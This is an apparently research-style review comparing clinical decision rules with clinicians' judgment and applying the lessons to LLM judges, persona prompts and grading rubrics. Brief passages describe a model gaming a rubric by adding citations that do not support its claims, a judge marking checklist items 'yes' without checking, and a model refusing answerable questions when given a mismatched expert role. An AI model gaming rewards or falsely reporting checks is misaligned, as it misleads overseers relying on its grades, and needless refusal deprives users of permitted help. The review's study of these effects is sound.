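"About the same" here means that the difference wasn't statistically significant, and in a small study even a big difference may not be. Sanders and colleagues also rated 87% of the studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two of four areas. The most common problem was that researchers who calculated the rule's result afterwards may already have known the diagnosis, which would favor the rule.

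Many decision rules have never been compared with doctors' judgment. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, cites a survey of one emergency medicine journal in which only 15 of 131 studies of decision aids made this comparison. Doctors did better in 29% of the comparisons, and the result was equal or mixed in 46%.

### The Ottawa ankle rules step by step

Canadian emergency doctors developed the Ottawa ankle rules in the early 1990s. Most people who come to an emergency department with a twisted ankle have no fracture, but doctors were X-raying a large share of them anyway. For the ankle itself, the rule works like this:

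1. Check whether the patient has pain around either of the bony knobs at the sides of the ankle. If not, the ankle needs no X-ray.
2. Press along the back edge and tip of the outer knob, covering the lowest 6 centimeters of the bone. If it is tender, order an X-ray.
3. Do the same on the inner side.
4. Find out whether the patient could take four steps, limping or not, right after the injury and again in the emergency department. If the patient could do so neither time, order an X-ray.
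5. If none of steps 2 to 4 calls for an X-ray, don't order one.

The rule has similar steps for the middle of the foot. Suppose a patient has a badly swollen, bruised ankle that is tender only at the front, and can hobble across the room. Under the rule, this patient does not need an X-ray. Swelling and bruising might alarm a doctor, but they are not among the rule's criteria.

In the Ottawa format, a single positive finding is enough to justify action, and no other finding can outweigh it. Other clinical rules use weights. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a formula for predicting nausea after surgery. The formula adds 1.27 if the patient is a woman, 0.78 if she will receive opioids, 0.72 if she doesn't smoke and 0.65 if she has a history of nausea or motion sickness, then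 converts the total into a probability. A weighted sum suits findings that each shift the odds a little, while the Ottawa format suits findings that each justify action alone, like the wrong gap between doses in the paracetamol example.

In medicine, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that a method flags, which is a different quantity from d′. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it clears. Sanders and colleagues report both figures for three studies of the Ottawa rules:

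| Patients | Fractures | Clinicians: sensitivity, specificity | Ottawa rules: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 647 adults | 41 | 98%, 66% | 98%, 26% |
| 18 adults | 3 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 67% |
| 80 children | 17 | 65%, 76% | 100%, 30% |

In the largest study, the rules and the clinicians each missed one of the 41 fractures. But the rules called for about 488 X-rays and the clinicians for about 246, so the clinicians look far better. In the study of children, the clinicians missed six of the 17 fractures and the rules missed none, but this comparison counts as "about the same" because the study was so small.

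The result from the largest study needs a serious qualification because the clinicians probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so a wrong guess would harm nobody. In a French randomized trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, the doctors' decisions determined who got an X-ray. Doctors using their own judgment X-rayed 99.6% of patients, and applying the rules reduced this to 79%. Doctors can apparently identify most of the unbroken ankles but don't act on that judgment when they are responsible for the result. The rules reduced X-rays by giving doctors a stricter standard for ordering them, even if the rules were no better than doctors' judgment at identifying fractures.

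### Why the two sets of reviews disagree

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences they found to thresholds. The developers of a diagnostic rule often set its threshold low so that it misses almost nobody, while clinicians' thresholds are unstated and vary from one doctor to the next. One study of 607 patients with a possible blood clot in the lung shows how much this matters. It compared the Wells score, a points system, with the doctors' opinion on whether another diagnosis was less likely than a clot:

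| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' opinion | 54% | 76% |
| Wells score, flagging 2 points or more | 79% | 57% |
| Wells score, flagging more than 4 points | 59% | 78% |

The score looks safer but more wasteful than the doctors' judgment with the low cut-off, and gives nearly the same results with the high one.

Thresholds don't explain every difference, though. In a later study of 1,038 patients with the same suspected condition, another points system, the revised Geneva score, had nearly the same sensitivity as the doctors (89% against 90%) but much lower specificity (33% against 58%), so it discriminated less well. The editorial *When do clinical decision rules improve patient care* says this study gives skilled clinicians good reason to abandon both of the rules tested.

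The reviews also measured different outcomes. A correlation or a percentage correct combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, so a method can win overall even if it misses more sick patients. Sanders and colleagues kept the two errors separate, which makes a clear win harder. But this stricter definition of winning wouldn't explain why clinicians in their review came out ahead more often than the rules did.

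In 33 of the 46 diagnostic comparisons, the studies had clinicians record their findings in a structured way, often including the items in the rule. This gave the clinicians something close to a rubric, with the final judgment left to them. Sanders and colleagues think this may have made the clinicians more accurate. If so, these studies mostly tested how much a fixed formula adds once the expert has already looked at the right things, and it usually added very little.

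Finally, diagnosing a fracture differs from predicting a career. The fracture already exists, the doctor can press on it, and an X-ray soon shows whether the doctor was right. An admissions officer predicts events years away and may never learn the outcome. The extra information from a physical examination is probably worth more than that from an interview, and quick feedback probably teaches doctors which signs to trust. No review has tested this explanation directly.

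*Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* (Rahmatinejad, Peiravi and colleagues, 2023) falls between the two groups because it tested emergency doctors' forecasts. Trainee doctors in Iran estimated each patient's chance of dying in the hospital. The study measured how often each method ranked a patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived, where 0.5 is chance. Across 2,205 patients, the doctors reached 0.68. A simple score based on bedside signs reached 0.70, which is not a significant difference. A longer score reached 0.74, but it included laboratory results that the doctors hadn't seen. The doctors also had information that the scores didn't use, such as each patient's history, so the study can't show whether a method did better because it combined information better or because it had better information.

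### Surgical checklists

People who recommend checklists for AI graders may have surgery in mind. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that the patient has had antibiotics, and counts the sponges before closing. The list is a memory aid to make sure that people do what they already know they should, and it produces no score or verdict.

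*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known evidence for the surgical checklist. It compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

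*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in 101 hospitals in the three months before the whole province adopted the checklists with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported that their staff nearly always completed the checklist. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and staff who complete a form because the province requires it may tick boxes without doing the checks.

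Neither study measured whether a checklist makes anyone's judgment more accurate, so they provide almost no evidence about grading. The Ontario result does suggest that designers of AI judges can't take a completed checklist as proof that the items were checked. A model can write "yes" beside an item without having looked for it in the text.

### What happens when clinicians can override a rule

In the studies so far, the rule and the clinician mostly worked separately, but in practice a clinician usually sees the rule's result and then decides. Sanders and colleagues found four studies that compared a rule alone with clinicians who had access to it and could override it. The table shows the share of patients each method cleared and the number of diagnoses it missed, calculated from the rates they report.

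| Rule and condition | Patients with the condition | Rule alone | Clinicians with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oudega rule, clot in the leg | 136 of 1,002 | Cleared 50%, missed 7 | Cleared 21%, missed 3 |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule, neck injury | 12 of 1,974 | Cleared 43%, missed 0 | Cleared 38%, missed 0 |
| Fenyo score, appendicitis | 256 of 830 | Cleared 66%, missed 25 | Cleared 63%, missed 0 |
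| Geneva score, clot in the lung | 71 of 277 | Cleared 55%, missed 20 | Cleared 53%, missed 8 |

In the first two studies, the clinicians were more cautious than the rule, but their extra caution achieved little. The family doctors caught four more leg clots but left about 290 more people needing further tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed clot is.

The other two studies are better evidence for human discretion. The clinicians caught many cases that the score missed while clearing almost as many patients, so they must have noticed something that the score leaves out. But the appendicitis result probably overstates the surgeons' accuracy. If they decided against operating, nobody examined the appendix, and the patient would count as a missed case only if the illness later appeared in the medical records, so a mild case that went away by itself would count as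 a correct decision.

These results are more favorable to overrides than the baseball experiment that Dawes and colleagues describe, probably because the doctors had examined the patients, whereas the baseball fans had only a general sense of the players. Meehl's broken leg is a fact about the individual case, and a physical examination is a good way to find such facts.

None of the four studies shows whether clinicians do better with a rule than without one. *Conceptualizations of clinical decision-making*, a 2020 review of emergency care for older people, covers 21 studies of clinicians' judgment when they were given a tool, a rule or a standard test. The aid helped in 13 studies and made no difference or worsened performance in the other 8.

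To override a rule well, clinicians need to know when they are right. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2024 study of treatment for self-injury, found that therapists' confidence was unrelated to whether their predictions were right. The therapists predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves with 63% accuracy, compared with 67% for a statistical model, a difference that could be due to chance. They didn't improve as they treated more patients, and adding their predictions to the model didn't improve it.

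Clinicians may also use a rule mainly when it supports their own judgment. According to *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models*, a 2025 review of emergency neurology, clinicians valued prognostic models partly because the models reassured them and added credibility to their own assessments. A doctor who wants reassurance will presumably welcome a result that agrees and look for reasons to dismiss one that doesn't. The rule would then increase the doctor's confidence without changing many decisions.

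### Expert ratings as inputs to a formula

If people are good at noticing information but bad at combining it, it makes sense for the expert to supply ratings and for a formula to turn them into a verdict. *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) tested this. People's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgments, even though they had no say in how those judgments were combined. In a second study, formulas built only from clinicians' speculations performed well compared with formulas fitted to data. Dana and Thomas conclude that clinicians provide information that a table of frequencies can't replace, but that the final decision should come from a formula.

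The ratings that a formula combines can be subjective. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman weighted the items based on earlier research. Some were nearly factual, such as how long the illness had lasted, while others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had a Freudian "anal" or "oral" character. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81%, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, since hospital staff also judged how well the treatment had worked. Few psychiatrists would defend those character types today, but the study suggests that subjective impressions can still be useful when a formula combines them consistently.

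A decision rule can include the doctor's overall impression as an input. The Wells score gives three points if the doctor thinks a clot is more likely than any other diagnosis. This is the opinion shown in the table of 607 patients above. The full score also counts facts such as a fast heart rate and recent surgery, but with the high cut-off it did only slightly better than the opinion alone. The doctors had probably already taken most of those facts into account.

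*Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement*, a 2024 pilot study, explains why a formula might need such an item. Risk tools built on medical records work less well for individuals than for populations, partly because the records rarely capture how severe a disease is. A family doctor who knows the patient can supply that information.

### What carries over to model judges

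The clinical evidence is a reason for designers to separate assessing a reply from combining the assessments into a score. A judge could answer narrow questions about the paracetamol reply and rate its overall impression, and code could then compute the total. The gain may be smaller than it was for psychologists, since language models are often more consistent. The diagnostic studies also suggest that directing an expert's attention to the right findings may achieve much of the benefit, whether or not a fixed formula then combines them.

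The finding that experience and training hardly affect accuracy is weak evidence against expert personas, because it concerns people who actually had the training, not models told that they are physicians.

Most clinical rules take inputs like age, heart rate or whether a bone hurts when pressed, and the hard part is deciding what they add up to. Grading free text is very different because getting the inputs right is often the hard part. For example, deciding whether a reply gives a safe gap between doses requires finding the advice, understanding it and knowing the correct gap. If the judge gets that wrong, even a perfectly consistent formula will pass the mistake on.

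Clinical rules also differ from grading rubrics in that they can usually be checked against a known outcome, such as a fracture on an X-ray or a missed clot discovered through a follow-up call. Cowley and colleagues describe three stages for developing a clinical rule: deriving it from patients with known outcomes, testing it on new patients, and measuring its effect on care. They advise against using a rule that has passed only the first stage, except perhaps in the setting it was built for. Most rubrics haven't reached the first stage. For an essay or a piece of advice, experts may not agree on what the right outcome is.

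Grove and Meehl suggest that clinics without outcome data build the formula from the pooled opinions of local experts. They expect it to do at least as well as those experts do now. A rubric written by a panel could work the same way, but testing it against the panel's own verdicts would measure agreement with the panel rather than accuracy.

The biggest difference from AI grading is that the patients in these studies had little reason to game the rule, and most of the evidence would be hard to fake. Job applicants do try to make a good impression, but they rarely know the formula and get only a few attempts, while a model in training may get many thousands.

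One of the best arguments for simple formulas is weaker when they are used to train a model. Kuncel and colleagues say that a formula keeps working as circumstances change, unless a factor that used to count in someone's favor starts to count against them, and that no study in their field has observed such a reversal. In training it could easily happen. When people write the answers, citing a source may be a sign of careful work, but once a rubric rewards citations, a model can learn to add ones that don't support its claims. The answers with the most citations may then be the least reliable.

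## Experiments that give the model or the judge a role

Telling a model that it is a physician might help, even though it gives the model no medical training or new facts about the patient. Models learn from text by many kinds of writers, and mentioning expertise could steer them toward writing as experts do. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested role prompts to developers. Anthropic's documentation includes the example "You are an expert AI tax analyst."

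Most experiments on role prompts test models that answer questions. The results also matter for judges, because a judge without an answer key has to work out the right answer itself.

### Roles for models that answer questions

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested roles on six models from OpenAI and Google. They used 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from the MMLU-Pro test. They ran each question 25 times under each prompt. The prompts gave the model the role of a world-class expert in one of eight fields, a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

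On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain, 9.8 percentage points, came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child, which Basil and colleagues attributed to a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash (by 8.9 points for the engineering expert) but none of the other five models. Roles that implied ignorance often lowered accuracy. When given an expert role from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer about 42% of the time, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the comparison isn't quite between a role and no role.

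Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles reduced accuracy on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. On the open-ended tasks of MT-Bench, long expert roles raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. These gains are hard to interpret because an LLM judge awarded the scores. Hu and colleagues note that the science role added no knowledge and mainly led to a structured format that suited the judge.

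They also told a model that it was a safety monitor, a role that resembles an overseer. This raised the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) that it refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. The model may only have become more likely to refuse any request, and a refusal rate on attacks alone can't rule that out.

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to a threshold. Five medical models sorted patients by whether they should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The cases were 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or ministroke and 201 routine cases. Only one sentence varied between conditions. In the main conditions, that sentence gave the model the role of an emergency physician or an emergency nurse.

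These roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones. They also made the models choose emergency care more often overall, by up to 21 points in one model. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether most patients need emergency care. The study doesn't compare the prompts at matched thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the models also got better at distinguishing urgent cases from the rest.

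Adjectives in the persona prompt were an unreliable way to set the threshold for emergency care. HuatuoGPT-o1, a 72-billion-parameter model, sent 72% of patients to emergency care when prompted as a "cautious" emergency physician and 69% when prompted as a "bold" one. Google's MedGemma sent more patients with the bold prompt (87%) than with the cautious one (85%).

The best case for roles comes from open-ended tasks. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, and wrote a version of each without the role. An LLM judge scored eight models' answers, using the same checklists for both versions. With the role, scores for expert depth rose by 1 to 20 points in seven models and stayed flat in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting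 sepsis led the model to discuss why the standard fluid treatment can endanger patients with brain injuries.

Each request also came with constraints that a program could check, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. The share of answers that met these constraints fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model when the request included a role. Answers with a role tended to be longer, but adjusting for length removed neither this drop nor the gain in depth. The drop was larger for constraints on an answer's content than for those on its outer format.

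This could matter for graders, because a judge with a rubric is supposed to apply only the listed criteria. If the loss carries over to grading, adding a role to a rubric prompt would make the judge follow the rubric less closely. But Ji and colleagues didn't test grading, and writing clinical guidelines as a cardiologist leaves much more room for elaboration than answering yes or no.

### Six roles for judges with an answer key

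*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested roles on judges. Two models each answered 32,412 questions on mathematics, science and common sense, which gave 64,824 answers to grade. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. A program determined the correct verdicts by comparing the final answers.

Five small judges, with between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, took part in the test of roles. They either gave a verdict at once, with a limit of 10 tokens (word fragments), or reasoned first, with a limit of 8,192. A system message ahead of the grading prompt assigned one of six roles: a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logician, a safety auditor or a judge of helpfulness. The table shows accuracy in percent:

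| Judge | Verdict | No role | Strict | Lenient | Other four roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Immediate | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 85.44 to 87.08 |
| | Reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 81.61 to 84.49 |
| Qwen3 4B | Immediate | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 88.35 to 89.74 |
| | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 87.84 to 88.01 |
| Qwen3 14B | Immediate | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 89.32 to 89.37 |
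| | Reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 87.80 to 88.24 |
| Phi-4 | Immediate | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 89.60 to 89.88 |
| | Reasoned | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 86.03 to 87.12 |
| Phi-4-mini | Immediate | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 86.69 to 87.75 |
| | Reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 83.62 to 87.44 |

The roles hardly affected the stronger judges. When Qwen3 14B gave immediate verdicts, its accuracy was 0.08 points higher under the best role than under the worst. The two large losses in accuracy both fit a shift in the judge's threshold for accepting an answer. As a lenient teacher, Llama 3.1 8B began to accept wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. A little under a third of the answers were wrong, so if all its new errors were of this kind, it accepted roughly an additional third of the wrong answers. As a strict reviewer that reasoned before giving a verdict, Phi-4-mini began to reject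 correct answers.

Across the 60 combinations of judge, verdict type and role, accuracy rose in 21 and fell in 39. The largest gain was 2.2 points and the largest loss was 11.9, so a designer who picked one of these roles without testing it would risk losing more accuracy than they could gain.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a role more chances to influence the verdict. That fits three of the judges, especially Phi-4-mini, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B varied less between roles when they reasoned first.

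Some of the smaller changes don't seem to come from the content of the roles. Qwen3 4B's immediate verdicts improved by 1.5 points under the strict role and by 2.2 under the lenient one. Opposite attitudes should not have the same effect, so the cause may be the extra text itself. Laddha and colleagues measure robustness as the gap between the best and worst roles, which can't show this effect because it leaves out the result with no role. The logician role tells the judge that facts matter only where they affect logical validity, which is bad advice for checking an answer against a key. Yet three of the five judges gave their most accurate immediate verdicts in that role, presumably because they mostly ignored it and followed the grading prompt.

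Hu and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Every role raised these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, whichever field the role came from.

This experiment provides only limited evidence about expert roles because the judge had an answer key. Expertise hardly helps a judge that only has to check whether two final answers match. Grading the paracetamol reply from the introduction is different because the judge has to know the safe gap between doses.

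The roles also contradicted the task. The grading prompt instructed judges to ignore the reasoning and grade only the final answer, while the strict role instructed them to penalize missing steps. The lenient role called for partial credit, but judges could only mark answers correct or incorrect. When Phi-4-mini rejected a right answer, it may have been following the strict role, but the experiment counted the rejection as an error. Laddha and colleagues describe the roles as adversarial, and the results mainly show how well a judge sticks to its task when given a conflicting instruction. This is useful if someone might tamper with the prompt, but it provides little evidence about roles chosen to fit the task.

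### Five roles for judges of search results

Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, studied judges without an answer key. To compare search engines, researchers need to know how relevant each document is to each query, and they increasingly get these grades from language models. The study used 54 mostly short, factual queries and 86 longer, more open-ended ones, all with human relevance grades for comparison. Six models graded summaries of the documents at temperature zero, with the same grading prompt each time. The only addition was an opening sentence that began "You are acting as" and named one of five roles:

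- someone with a personal interest in the query
- an expert in the query's subject
- someone deliberately unrelated to the query, such as a nightclub designer for a question about school tests
- an assessor who cares about evidence and credible sources
- a professional search quality rater

For the first three roles, the description for each query came from two collections, one of short character sketches and one of lists of professional skills.

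They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The table shows how each role changed a model's agreement with the human grades on the short queries, using the lists of skills for the two kinds of expert:

| Model | Subject expert | Unrelated expert | Evidence assessor | Search quality rater |
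|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.043 | −0.049 | −0.080 | −0.074 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.012 | −0.005 | +0.009 | +0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.037 | +0.017 | +0.016 | −0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.163 | −0.140 | −0.102 | −0.148 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.010 | +0.039 | +0.006 | −0.024 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.051 | −0.193 | +0.023 | +0.015 |

No role helped every model. Llama 3.1 8B got much worse under all of them, as small judges sometimes did in Laddha and colleagues' experiment. Model size doesn't fully explain this, because GPT-4o also moved away from the human grades under every role on both sets of queries.

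The comparison between the two experts is the most direct test of whether expertise matters. The subject expert did better in four of the six models, but by a wide margin only in Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the unrelated expert produced the largest gain of any role. Knowing about procurement contracts doesn't help judge whether a document answers a medical question, so this gain must come from something other than the expertise the role describes.

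Most of the changes were small shifts in strictness rather than reversals. For the stronger models, a role tended to raise or lower the scores of all the search systems together and left their order nearly intact. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two lists rank the same things, in this case the order from the model's grades and the order from human grades. On the short queries, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o mini, with or without a role. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.90 without a role to between 0.63 and 0.85 with one. A uniform shift in strictness does little harm to a ranking but would matter more for an overseer that blocks everything above a fixed score.

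The judges in both experiments are much weaker than the best current models. Roles might affect the best models even less, since the stronger judges were so stable, but GPT-4o's results are a reason not to assume this.

### Rewording as the baseline for any prompt effect

Adding a role changes a prompt's wording, and wording can change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. So a role's effect is informative only if it is larger than the effect of an ordinary rewording.

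Yagubyan tested this on ten pairs of answers with the same two small OpenAI judges as in the main experiment. One prompt began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked the model to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator. Each judge compared each pair 20 times under each prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair, the majority preferred a different answer under the second prompt. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording. Chance probably explains some of the changes. If a judge picks one answer 60% of the time, two batches of 20 trials will have opposite majorities about 19% of the time, even with identical prompts.

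The benchmark *JudgeSense* (2026) gives a judge pairs of differently worded prompts for the same decision and measures how often the decision stays the same. The paper notes that a judge's decisions also vary when the prompt doesn't change, so the raw figure reflects both this variation and the effect of the wording.

A judge's verdicts can vary widely between runs of the same prompt. If every pair had Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6%, two runs would disagree on 23.5% of pairs (2 × 0.136 × 0.864). Someone who graded each pair once with a role and once without would therefore see nearly a quarter of the verdicts change, even if the role had no effect.

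*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied six ways that paraphrases of a judge prompt can differ, including role framing. Across 50 prompts, none of the six consistently raised agreement between judge models, and the result gives no sign that role framing behaves differently from the other five. The paraphrases were not exact equivalents, as three annotators rated their similarity at 76 out of 100 on average.

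Neither Laddha and colleagues nor Mohtadi and colleagues included a reworded prompt without a role. The two collections of descriptions in the search study partly make up for this because they describe the same kind of role in different ways. With Qwen 2.5 7B on the short queries, subject experts from the character sketches raised agreement with people by 0.019, while those from the lists of skills lowered it by 0.051. This difference of 0.07 is larger than most of the effects in the table above. At least for this model, how the prompt describes the expert seems to matter about as much as whether it includes one.

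### Roles that contain criteria

The bigger problem is that many of these "roles" are partly rubrics. The strict reviewer's prompt in Laddha and colleagues' study has six sentences, and only the first says who the judge is. The rest list what to evaluate, what to penalize and what to do when unsure. The prompts in the three studies break down like this:

| Role | Who the judge is | Criteria | Threshold or rule |
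|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (Laddha and colleagues) | A highly critical academic reviewer | Facts, logic, completeness, support for claims, precise terms | Lower the score if uncertain |
| Lenient (Laddha and colleagues) | A supportive teacher | Whether the core idea is right, effort, clarity of intent | Give partial credit and go easy on minor errors |
| Safety (Laddha and colleagues) | A safety auditor | Evidence for claims, cautious language | Give a low score for any invented fact, name or number |
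| Evidence (Mohtadi and colleagues) | An assessor | Facts, support, credible sources | Penalize speculation even in documents on the right topic |
| Search quality rater (Mohtadi and colleagues) | A professional rater | Only a mention of standard guidelines | None |
| Emergency physician (Abdullahi and colleagues) | An emergency physician | None | None |

The safety auditor's prompt contains something close to a decision rule. If the prompt had made judges more accurate, the improvement could have come from the auditor's identity, the attention to evidence or the rule about invented facts. The cause of the losses is equally unclear. Llama 3.1 8B may have passed wrong answers because it was playing a supportive teacher, or because the prompt told it not to penalize minor errors heavily. A designer who wanted to avoid the problem would need to know which part of the prompt caused it.

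The search study allows a rough comparison, since the evidence assessor has criteria and almost no identity, while the search quality rater has an identity and almost no criteria. Across six models and two sets of queries, the evidence assessor agreed with people more in eight cases and the rater in three, with one tie. This slightly favors criteria over identity, but many of the differences are tiny, and the human graders were judging relevance rather than evidence.

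A role can imply grading criteria even when the prompt states none. Calling a model a data scientist suggests which methods a good answer should discuss, and calling it an emergency physician suggests that missing a stroke is worse than admitting a patient unnecessarily. This may well be how roles help when they do. If so, the designer could write down the implied criteria so that other people can check and correct them. With only a role, the criteria depend on the model's idea of the profession, which may differ from one model to the next.

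### What a clean experiment would vary

A cleaner experiment would vary the role and the criteria separately, so that each appears with and without the other. Suppose a judge grades medical replies with known faults, and its accuracy without a role is 70% when it has no criteria and 80% when it has them. Adding "You are a strict expert pharmacist" could then give any of these invented results:

| Accuracy with the role and no criteria | Accuracy with the role and criteria | Likely explanation |
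|---|---|---|
| 76% | 80% | The role helped by implying criteria that the rubric already states |
| 76% | 86% | The role adds something that the criteria don't |
| 76% | 77% | The role helps alone but interferes with the rubric |
| 70% | 80% | The role does nothing |

An experiment that tested the role only in prompts without criteria couldn't distinguish the first three results, because all of them would look like a success for role prompts. The third would be a problem for designers who routinely put a role at the top of a detailed rubric, and Ji and colleagues' findings on instruction following make it plausible.

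The role needs several controls. Replacing it with an unrelated expert role or a neutral passage of the same length would show whether any extra text has the same effect. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that irrelevant details in a role should not change performance, so another version could mention the pharmacist's hobbies. Each condition would need several wordings and repeated runs to separate the effect of the role from the effect of rewording and from random variation in the judge's verdicts.

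The judges should also give graded scores, so that researchers can compare prompts at matched thresholds. The experiments should include tasks without a reference answer, because expertise could matter there.

An experiment on roles has to be fairly large to detect a small change in accuracy. If a role changes 20% of the verdicts, in either direction, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(0.20/n), where n is the number of items. With 500 items that is 2 percentage points, so a real gain of 2 points would be hard to tell from chance. With 5,000 items it is 0.6 points. Laddha and colleagues' 64,824 answers are more than enough to detect a gain of that size. Yagubyan's ten pairs can show that wording matters, but not which prompt is more accurate.

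## Experiments that add, remove or rewrite a rubric

Many role prompts contain grading criteria, so changing only the rubric and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed is a cleaner test of the criteria's effect. Researchers have tried this with chatbot answers, law exams and student essays. Some judges did better with a rubric, some barely changed, and one became clearly less accurate.

### Agreement with people

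Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of a judge's prompt and measured how far its scores still matched human ones. The answers came from BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks with handwritten criteria for each item. The full prompt included those criteria, a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer worth 5. Each judge scored every answer five times, and the table shows the correlation between its average score and the human score:

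| What the prompt included | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria hurt both judges more than removing the reference answer did. The criteria and the reference answer also partly substitute for each other. Adding criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.151 when the prompt had no reference answer and by 0.075 when it had one. For Llama, the gains were 0.235 and 0.086. A judge can presumably work out some of the criteria from an example of excellent work, so a rubric helps most when nobody has written a model answer.

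Criteria helped more than repeated scoring did. Averaging five scores, rather than using one score at temperature zero, raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.635 to 0.666.

The human raters probably worked from the same criteria. If so, a judge without the criteria had to match a standard it had not been given. The experiment would then show that criteria are a good way to tell a judge what the raters wanted, but not that they make a judge better at recognizing quality in general.

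Yamauchi and colleagues also found that a shorter rubric describing only scores 1 and 5 worked at least as well as one describing all five, so explaining the difference between a 3 and a 4 may not help these judges.

### Consistency across runs, judges, pairs and languages

On the same tasks, criteria had almost no effect on how consistently GPT-4o scored when it wrote out its reasoning first. Krippendorff's alpha across the five runs was 0.908 with criteria and 0.909 without them. When GPT-4o gave only a score, removing the criteria lowered alpha from 0.912 to 0.818. Written reasoning and written criteria seem to make a judge more consistent in similar ways, so a judge that has one gains little from the other.

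Criteria had a larger effect on agreement between different judges in a study of the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro grade 15 essay answers, each out of 10. When the judges received both the official grading regulation and a model answer, alpha among the three was 0.77. It fell to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer.

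The model answer mattered more here, the reverse of what Yamauchi and colleagues found, probably because these legal questions depend on particular sections of the Thai civil code, and a judge without the model answer has to solve the case before it can grade an answer. The figures are rough, because with only 15 answers the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91. The figures also measure agreement between the judges, not accuracy.

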